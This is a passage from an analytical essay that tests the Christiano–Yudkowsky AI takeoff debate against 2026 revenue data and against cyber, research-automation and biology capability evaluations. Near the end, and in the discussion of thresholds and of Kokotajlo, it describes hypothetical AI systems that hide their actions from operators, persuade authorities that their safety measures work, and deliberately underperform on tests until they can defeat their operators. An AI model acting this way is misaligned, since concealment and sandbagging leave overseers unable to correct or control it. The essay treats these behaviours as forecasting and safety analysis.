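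Christiano guessed that revenue from Codex would climb quickly to a starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky answered that he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it took a massive leap within two and programmers adopted it everywhere. They considered a bet that Christiano would win if revenue grew as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if growth was jumpier, but they never agreed on how to measure jumpiness.

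The table compares later company statements with the highest path consistent with Christiano's guess, which starts at $10 million at the end of 2021. Cursor is a code editor made by Anysphere, and Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, a program that carries out whole programming tasks. The sums are run rates, meaning current revenue scaled to a full year.

| Date | Product | Company statement | Christiano's path |
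|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | GitHub Copilot | A bigger business than all of GitHub was in 2018 | $60 million |
| June 2025 | Cursor | Over $500 million | $110 million |
| November 2025 | Cursor | Over $1 billion | $150 million |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion | $150 million |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion | $170 million |

Christiano's guess about the level of revenue was far too low. By February 2026, Claude Code alone was earning about 15 times what his path implied for the whole technology. He was also wrong about the growth rate. Cursor's revenue doubled in about five months in 2025, and Claude Code's was doubling roughly every two months that winter.

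He did better on smoothness, though the evidence is thin because companies choose which milestones to announce. According to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Claude Code passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release. That growth looks less sudden alongside Cursor, a similar product that was already earning hundreds of millions of dollars a year when Claude Code was new. The two reached $1 billion at about the same time. Buyers were already paying large sums for such products before the period of fastest growth.

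Neither outcome Yudkowsky named came true, since the technology didn't stagnate and the steep climb came in the fourth and fifth years instead of the first two. He had also treated such a wide range of outcomes as unsurprising that the result gives him little credit. Christiano's forecast was more informative, but its numbers were wrong.

OpenAI now uses the name Codex for its coding agent. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that Codex's daily usage rose tenfold in less than three months from early August 2026. This figure can't be added to the table because usage can rise much faster than revenue if a company offers low prices to win customers.

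### Anthropic's growth

Anthropic has the best-documented revenue of any large AI developer because it published its accounts in October 2026, before a planned sale of shares. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). That is 9.4-fold growth in one year and 11.9-fold in the next. On AI Impacts' measure, the 2025 figure is only about five weeks ahead of the previous year's trend.

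Run rates give a more detailed picture. Anthropic's was about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and $9 billion at the end, a ninefold increase. The company then announced $14 billion on 12 February 2026 and over $30 billion on 6 April. At ninefold growth a year, the time needed to go from 14 to 30 is

log(30 ÷ 14) ÷ log(9) = 0.35 years

or about 4.2 months. Anthropic took 1.7 months, so it gained about two and a half months on the trend.

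A ten-year discontinuity was never possible on a metric growing this fast, because it would have required a run rate of nearly 50 billion billion dollars in April, hundreds of thousands of times the output of the world economy. A one-year lead is a more useful threshold here. It would have required a run rate of about $170 billion. That would still have been a very large jump by any ordinary standard, and nothing close to it happened.

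The next table shows the run rate through October. The May figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the July figure comes from one unnamed person quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). The last two figures are Anthropic's own, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*.

| Date in 2026 | Run rate | Months since end of 2025 | Months of progress at the 2025 rate | Lead in months |
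|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $14 billion | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 April | $30 billion | 3.2 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| May | $47 billion | 4 to 5 | 9.0 | 4 to 5 |
| End of July | $65 billion | 7 | 10.8 | 3.8 |
| 30 September | $71 billion | 9 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| 31 October | $81 billion | 10 | 12.0 | 2.0 |

Anthropic's revenue lead over its old trend grew to four or five months in the spring, then shrank to two months by the end of October.

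EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic calculates its run rate by annualizing 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, using internal data that no outsider has verified. One unusually busy month can therefore raise the run rate a lot.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue is more reliable and gives a similar result. It grew from $376 million in the first quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or about 88% a quarter. Extending that trend gives $8.9 billion for the second quarter of 2026 and $16.8 billion for the third. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter, about five weeks ahead of the trend, and $17 billion in the third, almost exactly on it.

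A match within about 1% must be partly luck. Most commentators reasonably described the third quarter as a slowdown. Growth fell from 144% to 47%, as Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports, and Anthropic added fewer dollars than in the quarter before. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products is close to saturation. If so, revenue will fall well below the old trend. That wouldn't count against the gradualist claim, which is about sudden leaps upward.

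### OpenAI and the combined total

OpenAI's finance chief put its annualized revenue at $6 billion for 2024 and over $20 billion for 2025, growth of about 3.3-fold. Press reports put it above $40 billion in mid-August 2026, almost exactly on that trend. At the end of September, a report based on unnamed sources put it near $70 billion. If both reports are right, OpenAI's revenue grew in about six weeks by as much as the trend implies for five to six months. OpenAI would then be about four months ahead of trend, much like Anthropic in the spring.

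According to Fortune, Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic might well overtake OpenAI within a year. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) reported in August that it had. Six weeks later the two companies were about level.

Adding their run rates together removes some of this movement. The total was about $7 billion at the end of 2024, $29 billion at the end of 2025, $105 billion around the start of August 2026 and $141 billion at the end of September. At the earlier growth rate of about fourfold a year, the last rise would have taken two and a half months instead of roughly two. Customers switching between the companies may explain part of the apparent jump at one and stall at the other.

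The total is only approximate. *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Anthropic counts the full price of sales it makes through cloud companies, including the part those companies keep. Nearly half of its revenue comes through them, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). A company that counted only its own share would report less revenue for the same sales. The difference in method affects comparisons of size but has little effect on how smooth revenue growth looks, as long as each company keeps to one method.

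### How revenue can stay smooth while ability jumps

Claude Opus 5, released in late July 2026, scored about 20 times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games as Anthropic's previous best model, but the company's revenue run rate rose by only about 9% in the two months after the release. Few customers pay an AI system to play unfamiliar games. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that people disliked Opus 5 and the two versions before it, and mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter.

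Even when customers want an ability, they need time to adopt it. Suppose every customer has a one-year contract, with renewals spread evenly over the year, and a new model suddenly makes the service worth twice as much to all of them. If each agrees to pay double at renewal, monthly revenue rises steadily, by a twelfth of its old level each month, and takes a year to double even though the service improved all at once.

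Anthropic is less exposed to this delay than most software companies. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that most of its revenue comes from usage charges, which can rise as soon as a customer gives the model more work. But Hindustan Times reports that many companies have begun to limit how much their engineers can spend.

Limited computing capacity can also hold back revenue. Anthropic spent 48% of its sales on computing power in the second quarter of 2026. Its purchase commitments and leases for the year starting in October total $70.7 billion, nearly all for computing. If computing still took 48% of sales, that would support about $147 billion of revenue, a little over twice the third quarter's pace. Ninefold growth would bring revenue to about $600 billion. Anthropic can buy more capacity, get more from each chip or raise its prices, but a sudden improvement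 in Claude couldn't increase revenue ninefold overnight without enough chips to serve the extra demand.

Companies also choose when to release a model. Christiano expected usefulness to rise smoothly but thought arbitrary release decisions would determine the size of the steps between releases. Ajeya Cotra, who joined the follow-up discussion with him and Yudkowsky, worries about longer delays. Mogensen and Stockton's *Beyond benchmarks* summarizes her warning that a company far ahead of its rivals could sell products only slightly better than theirs and keep its best system secret. Its revenue would then reflect the products it sold, while its private systems could be improving much faster. She suggests that companies publish their highest internal test scores on a fixed schedule, such as every three months, whether or not they have a new product.

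Smooth revenue is therefore weak evidence that ability has risen smoothly, and weaker still for dangerous abilities that nobody sells.

### How revenue can jump while ability is smooth

A buyer may have no use for an AI system until it reaches a certain level of reliability. Suppose a firm pays a programmer $100 to do a task. An AI attempt costs $10, and checking the result takes $30 of the programmer's time. If the attempt fails, the programmer does the task anyway. With a success rate of p, the average cost of trying the AI first is

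$40 + $100 × (1 − p)

At a success rate of 35%, this comes to $105, so the firm buys nothing. At 45%, it comes to $95, so the firm has a reason to use the AI on every task of this kind. A modest improvement raises the seller's revenue from this firm from zero to $10 a task.

Such jumps would happen at different success rates for different customers. A firm that can check the work for $10 would start buying at a success rate of 20%, while a firm whose checking costs $60 would wait until 70%. If these thresholds are widely spread, total revenue can rise gradually even though each customer starts buying abruptly. Total revenue would jump only if many customers had similar thresholds or copied one another.

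Anthropic's revenue growth in early 2026 may be a partial example. It sped up sharply between January and May, while the best score on Epoch AI's index kept rising at its usual pace. The AI Futures Project wrote at the time that coding had progressed faster than it expected, and that the growth in coding agents' usefulness and popularity might be an even bigger change. Coding agents may have become reliable enough for many firms at about the same time.

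Fashion may also have contributed to the surge. Hindustan Times mentions a short-lived craze earlier in the year for "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible (developers charge by the token, a small piece of text). Such spending can rise and fall without any change in what the models can do. The accounts don't show how much of the surge came from better models and how much from enthusiasm, but the slower growth afterwards suggests that enthusiasm contributed.

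Prices can affect revenue even more directly. If a company doubles its price and customers use the model as much as before, revenue doubles overnight with no change in the model's ability.

### Earnings and the value of the work

Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that what a company earns from a technology is not the same as what the technology is worth to its users. If several companies sell similar products, competition may keep their earnings far below that value, and an improvement may not raise them much.

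Suppose an AI system saves a customer $60 on a task and costs its maker $5 to run. A sole supplier could charge nearly $60, but a group of equal competitors would charge about $5. The customer gets the same work either way, but the industry's revenue is about 12 times higher with a sole supplier. If a second company caught up just as the technology improved, revenue could fall while the value of the work rose.

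Revenue can also overstate value, because customers may pay for a tool before they know whether it helps. Mogensen and Stockton note that a 2025 METR trial found that AI slowed experienced software developers down. Cursor and Claude Code were growing very quickly that year. A more recent METR trial suggests that AI speeds developers up, but problems with its method make the result uncertain.

Some forecasters therefore try to measure the benefit directly. The AI Futures Project considers revenue one possible guide to how close AI is to automating coding, but prefers a measure it calls coding uplift. This is how much faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no improvement, so the group tracks the uplift minus 1. If engineers go from working 1.2 times as fast to 1.4 times as fast, the benefit doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Cotra also thinks productivity inside AI companies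 is the most important thing to watch. She would ask, for instance, what share of changes to a company's code AI both writes and reviews, with hardly any human involvement.

Christiano said that a tenfold return on research spending wouldn't surprise him in a case picked for its success. By that standard, Anthropic's operating results are unsurprising, since its costs have grown along with its sales. It made an operating loss of $0.7 billion on $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, and another loss of about $0.6 billion in the third quarter.

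Anthropic's market value fits his view less well. Its operating expenses from 2023 to September 2026 total about $51 billion, and NDTV Profit reports that it is seeking a valuation of about $1 trillion, roughly 20 times as much. A successful company is the kind of selected case he had in mind, and the valuation depends on investors' hopes, including for the return on about $900 billion of spending commitments. Still, the ratio is about twice the one he said wouldn't surprise him.

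### Adoption and economic output

The number of organizations using AI can't grow as fast as revenue for long, because the number of organizations is limited. Financial Express reports that over 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, compared with just over 950 a year earlier. They included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Even if all the others joined them, the number of Fortune 500 companies in this group would less than double.

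Most further growth among such companies must therefore come from heavier use. That was already happening in 2026. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

Economic output has moved far less. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, and Anthropic's run rate rose by $72 billion in the first ten months of 2026. If all of that had been added to world output, it would have raised output by 0.06%. The contribution could be smaller, because some customers were paying Anthropic instead of somebody else, or larger, because some got more value than they paid for. Either way, the effect would be hard to see in a figure that normally grows by about 3% a year.

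Christiano thought in 2021 that AI revenue could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year just from money that technology companies were already spending on research and development. Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level by autumn 2026, so the lack of a visible effect on output is consistent with his view. He also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. No such year has come yet, but Yudkowsky agreed that one would look like the start of Christiano's scenario if AI clearly caused the growth and it wasn't a rebound from a recession.

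Yudkowsky expected output to stay near its trend until the end, largely because of the regulatory barriers he had described. He argued that governments could already double output by opening their borders and letting people build more houses, but they forbid both. Even perfect machine translation wouldn't remove most barriers to trade or migration. Ordinary growth in 2026 therefore doesn't favor either man's view, since both allow for it at this stage.

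If Anthropic's run rate kept to its 2025 trend of ninefold growth a year, it would go from $81 billion to more than today's world output in a little over three years. Either its growth slows a great deal before then, as it has started to, or the world economy begins to grow faster than it ever has.

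## Strategically decisive abilities that are not sold or well measured

Revenue only tracks abilities that customers pay for. The abilities that matter most in the takeoff debate are those that could give a company, a government or an AI system a lasting advantage over everyone else, such as breaking into well-defended computers or doing AI research without people. Some of these may never be sold. If effort is what keeps progress smooth, an ability that nobody sells or tracks could jump while sales of ordinary AI products grow steadily.

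A gradualist who infers smooth growth in strategic power from smooth growth in revenue must therefore also assume either that the decisive abilities improve along with the ones people buy, or that somebody pays for the decisive ones directly while they are still weak.

### Early payment and sudden thresholds

Christiano argued mainly that a worse version of a system would already have been valuable earlier, and he applied this argument to military power. Somebody could have built a weaker system earlier, gained a large military advantage, and used it to take the later developer's resources. The same reasoning applies to research, because a system that speeds up a laboratory's work is valuable to the laboratory even if no customer ever uses it. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he imagines people making strategic decisions about AI when "everything is already going crazy". He thinks his opponents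 imagine a world much like 2018, except that somebody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

Yudkowsky thought this answer assumed too much. It requires that owners can control their most powerful systems well enough to use them in a conflict, that a system from six months earlier would supply most of the same military power, and that no developer has the kind of lead DeepMind once had.

He also described how a weaker system could have no visible effect. An AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators would probably get caught if it acted against them, so it has a reason to do nothing. If it improved slightly and could hide everything, it would be free to act, and the effect would go from nothing to something possibly catastrophic. Similarly, planes did not enter the record of Atlantic crossings until they had enough range to make the trip.

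Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its trend until a system crossed some such threshold. He again compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, in which neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. A pile in which each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 others behaves very differently from one in which it leads to 1.001.

A simple model shows how much this comparison supports. Suppose each improvement to an AI system enables k further improvements on average. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads in the end to this many, counting itself:

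total = 1 + k + k² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the total keeps growing until something else stops the process.

Yudkowsky is right that a tiny change in k can make a huge difference to the outcome, but that difference need not appear quickly. When k is 1.01, each round of improvements is 1% bigger than the one before, so the size of a round doubles after about 70 rounds. That takes nearly six years if each round lasts a month, and about three days if each lasts an hour. A laboratory with k at 0.9 would also be getting ten improvements for every one its researchers made, which it would surely notice. The amount of warning therefore depends on how fast k rises and how long a round takes, and neither man had figures for these.

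### What smooth revenue can't decide

Near the end of their 2021 exchange, Christiano conceded a point that limits the use of revenue as evidence. He said his main update was that Yudkowsky doesn't really predict that someone will come out of nowhere with a model that earns a lot of money, even though Yudkowsky thinks someone could do so with a model that ends the world. On this view, regulation and general reluctance would hold back the product but not the catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed and added that the dangerous system might just be the first to pass a threshold.

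Christiano recognized that this removed many of the tests they might have used. Smooth revenue is evidence against the prediction that AI products will go from nothing to enormous sales in one step, but it is little evidence for or against the prediction that sales will be ordinary until the world suddenly changes.

Revenue from coding assistants counts slightly against Yudkowsky. He said that if he had to bet on a big jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as Codex. That revenue then grew much faster than Christiano forecast, but it passed through many intermediate levels.

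### Kokotajlo's case against economic output

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives a more general argument that economic output is a poor measure of takeoff. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Certain AI abilities would bring about that point after some delay, and certain abilities would speed up growth in world output after some delay. Unless the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar, either event could come years before the other.

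He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

- New abilities tend to appear in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day can't replace many ordinary workers, but a political faction might gladly pay that much for its advice.
- Speeding up the whole economy requires new products, factories and sales, often against established companies. A political or military takeover can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
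- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it never reaches the market.
- An AI with harmful aims might only need to persuade the authorities that its safety measures work and that its critics are too cautious.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European colonialism. World output in 1700 seems to have been on the same trend as in antiquity, and it did not grow much faster until around 1850. But by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was clear by then which societies would dominate the world.

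Kokotajlo calls his arguments inconclusive and the precedent far from perfect. The precedent does show that power can shift long before output does, which is a good reason to distrust output as a warning signal. But it is little evidence that strategic abilities arrive suddenly. European states and merchants spent heavily on ships and guns, their conquests took about two centuries, and someone who tracked naval power instead of output could have seen the change coming.

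He would judge the speed of takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects share the lead and how strange the world has become. In one of his scenarios, takeoff is slow by these standards even though world growth goes from 3% a year to 300% without stopping at 30%. These conditions are closer to what people care about than output is, but most are hard to measure, so it would be difficult to tell whether any had broken a trend.

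### Four ways to escape the market

A strategic ability can lack the discipline of a market in four ways, and the claim about optimized metrics predicts something different for each:

- Nobody sells the ability. The claim still predicts smooth progress if somebody pays to improve it for their own use, as AI companies do with tools for their own researchers. It allows jumps if nobody is trying to improve the ability.
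- Nobody can measure the ability well. Engineers can't aim accurately at a quality they can't measure, so the claim gives little reason to expect smooth progress even if people want the ability. Nobody would recognize a jump until someone used it.
- A developer measures the ability but withholds it. The claim predicts smooth progress in the developer's own results if it was working on the ability. Everyone else may get the ability in one large step.
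- The ability is a by-product of skills that sell. The claim predicts more jumps in the by-product than in the skill developers are aiming at. The closer the link between the two, the less room there is for a jump in one without the other.

An ability can belong to several of these groups at once, or move between them. Computer hacking has done both.

### Cyber ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. For each task in its main collection, it estimates how long a human expert would need. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

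In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether these results were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

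The change in doubling time from eight months to 4.7 matters for planning, because over two years the length of task would grow about 34-fold instead of eightfold. The revised estimate did not depend on any one model, since it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out.

AISI can't say how far above the trend the two newer models were, because the tests were almost too easy for them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, despite a limit on how much text it could process. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit.

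A harder test, AISI's simulated company network, gave clearer results. A complete attack on the network takes 32 steps, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish one. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

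The average number of steps completed rose by 38% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the share of complete attacks rose from 0% to 30%. Counting only complete attacks therefore makes the improvement look more sudden, as it does in other tests with many steps. But complete attacks also matter to an attacker who wants control of a whole network.

The simulated network was easier to attack than many real targets because it had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

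Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives the best estimate of the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known weakness. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

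Seven months is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which no metric growing this fast could reach. Defenders can more usefully compare it with the time they need to repair their systems. If a company needs a year to fix its weaknesses and an attacker's tools arrive seven months early, the company loses more than half of that time.

### A by-product or a target?

The developers give different accounts of how their models gained these skills. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and the model's skills came from its training in coding, reasoning and working on its own. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI says it trained an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, to identify software vulnerabilities.

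If both accounts are right, the larger jump came from the company that was not aiming at cyber ability, which fits the claim that discontinuities occur mainly on metrics nobody was optimizing. This is weak support because it compares only two models, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.5 differently from GPT-5.3-Codex. Outsiders also can't check what was in either company's training data.

The jump in cyber ability may have been mostly a jump in general ability. Anthropic's own index of its models' capabilities had been rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that trend, according to company figures in the discussion of *Over eight months of progress in two*. That is a lead of about five months, well within the range Epoch AI gives for cyber ability.

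The two leads come from different tests and trend lines, so their closeness may be partly luck. But if cyber ability closely follows general ability, forecasters should worry less about a hidden skill leaping ahead while everything else improves smoothly, and more about general ability itself. Developers were spending heavily to improve general ability, and it still came out five months ahead of trend, which is a small break in an optimized metric.

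### Finding weaknesses and spending money

Nobody has a good public measure of the ability to find new software weaknesses, which is a different skill from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found no test of finding weaknesses in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it looked at how many serious weaknesses 21 large organizations had recorded. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

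Money could explain much of this apparent jump in ability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it also started Project Glasswing, which offered selected organizations up to $100 million in credits to search their software for weaknesses. If earlier models could have found many of the same weaknesses, the count may have jumped because the organizations searched harder, which would fit reading (b), a sudden increase in effort.

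Some evidence suggests that earlier models were already good at finding software weaknesses. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had reportedly used several AI tools before they tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is only one program, and a hard test because it has been checked so heavily, so Mythos Preview may still have been better on other software. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in finding weaknesses were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which weaknesses were serious.

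To separate ability from spending, a tester would have to give old and new models the same budget and software. Without that comparison, a large rise in the number of discoveries can't show whether the skill jumped.

### Withholding a measured ability

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a similar model for an equally restricted release. In June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic offered partners a successor, Mythos 5, and sold the public a version with extra safeguards, Fable 5.

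Forecasters could not have detected this ability from revenue when it arrived, because most customers could not buy it. The public still knew about it because Anthropic announced it and AISI published its test results. Forecasters are most likely to miss a withheld ability when the developer also keeps the test results private.

Safeguards can also turn smooth progress into a sudden change for users. Suppose the cyber skill of new models doubles every five months, but safeguards limit users to the skill of models from 15 months earlier. Breaking the safeguards would then raise the usable skill eightfold at once, even though the underlying skill grew smoothly. Anthropic reports that breaking the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is extremely difficult, though not impossible.

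OpenAI was restricting access before Mythos Preview appeared. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became OpenAI's first model with a "high" cybersecurity rating. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was acting as a precaution. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* describes a trial intended to give defenders its most capable models first. Acting as a precaution gives outsiders earlier notice than waiting for proof of danger would.

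Cyber ability is also becoming a product. OpenAI's *Daybreak* says that Codex Security, a tool that looks for weaknesses and suggests repairs, has scanned more than 30,000 codebases since March 2026. Finding a weakness to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to attack. If discontinuities occur mainly on metrics nobody is optimizing, large breaks in this skill should become less common as companies spend more on improving its defensive use, unless spending jumps again.

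### Automating AI research

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research even if they can't sell the result, so they optimize for it. If discontinuities occur mainly on metrics nobody was optimizing, progress in research automation should be smooth.

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could check such a prediction, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of AI progress would be. Anthropic has since tried to supply one in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude, under human supervision, "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

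Simple arithmetic shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the company's researchers do as much work as before and Claude's work comes on top of it. If Claude's share of the total is s, then

total work = researchers' work ÷ (1 − s)

A share of 26% makes the total about 1.35 times what the researchers do alone. A doubling would require a share of 50%. The 1.35 figure may overstate how much Claude-led work speeds up progress, because some of that work may be less valuable and people have to supervise it. But the figure also leaves out the help Claude gives on work led by people, which could increase the pace.

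The index may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved. A project counts only when Claude passes some level of independence, so many projects can start to count at about the same time after a modest improvement. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the models judged February's work and August's by the same standard.

Christiano thought that once AI contributed as much to AI research as people did, takeoff would be something like a year away, rather than weeks. He gave a sequence in which AI makes the whole field twice as fast, doubles its speed again six months later, and again three months after that. If each later doubling took half as long as the one before, all of them together would fit into 12 months:

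6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12

Something, such as a shortage of chips, would stop the sequence before it became infinite. But the sequence shows that Christiano's version of gradual progress could leave only about a year between a doubling of research speed and a completely different world.

A share of 26% means that Claude contributes about 35% as much as the researchers do, if every piece of work is equally valuable. If that contribution doubled every year, it would match theirs after about 18 months. If it kept growing as fast as the index did from February to August, it would match theirs in less than two months. The second estimate is hard to believe, given how the index works, but the gap between the two estimates shows how little warning people can get from a new measure before it has a reliable trend.

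Revenue is a better measure of progress in research automation than in most strategic abilities. AI companies sell coding agents to outside programmers and use similar tools themselves, so a large improvement in their internal tools would usually have an obvious commercial use. A company might still decide that its best system was more valuable for its own research than as a product.

### Biology

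Developers do not sell help with making biological weapons, and they try to prevent their models from giving it. But the relevant knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology, which customers do want. The ability to help make these weapons is therefore an unsold by-product, so a sudden jump in it would be consistent with the claim that discontinuities occur mainly on metrics nobody was optimizing.

Testers do measure how much AI helps people with dangerous biological work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a study in which AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable laboratory plan for recreating a virus, compared with using the internet alone. Anthropic also includes biological tests in its safety evaluation of Mythos Preview.

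A randomized trial published in 2026 gave a less alarming result. It tested whether AI from mid-2025 helped novices with practical laboratory work, and found no significant effect on the main outcome, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because writing a plan and carrying it out require different skills. If a novice's main difficulty is handling materials correctly, a much better plan may not help them finish. A small study can also miss a moderate effect, so an insignificant result doesn't show that the effect was zero.

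Neither result can show whether models' biological ability is advancing smoothly, because one trial gives only one data point. If a later trial with newer models found a large benefit, people might describe it as a sudden change, even if the benefit had grown steadily in between. The results also don't cover expert users, who may need different kinds of help.

### Jumps that come from late measurement

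Infrequent tests can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, but the longest task in the test takes 12 hours. Once models can complete that task, the score can't rise. If testers introduce harder tasks 14 months later, models will be able to complete tasks of about 96 hours. Anyone who took the earlier scores at face value would see an eightfold jump, even though the pace of progress hadn't changed.

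AI Impacts' formula would correctly give this jump a size of about zero, but it works only with a trend from before the test reached its limit. If a new ability has no earlier measurements, nobody can tell from the first result whether it rose steadily or leapt.

Measurement problems can also hide a real jump. Epoch AI found that some early comparisons between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Scores on many of the tests were also so close to the maximum that a better model could barely score higher. The gap became clear only after testers used the April version and harder tests. AISI's improved result on the 32-step network also came from a newer version of the same model, so it would not appear in a list of release dates.

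The choice of scale matters even if testers measure often. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose intelligence triples every year on a scale that researchers can observe only indirectly. Tripling from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper, but tripling from 66 to 200 changes society completely because it takes the AI past the human level.

The essay also considers an AI that deliberately performs badly. Suppose its true score on this scale is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs to reach 800 before it can defeat its operators. It has a reason to hide its progress for the year this takes. Testers would see a flat line followed by a fourfold jump, and testing more often would not help if the system could recognize every test. They would need evidence that does not depend on its cooperation, such as the amount of computing power used to train it or an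 analysis of its internal workings.
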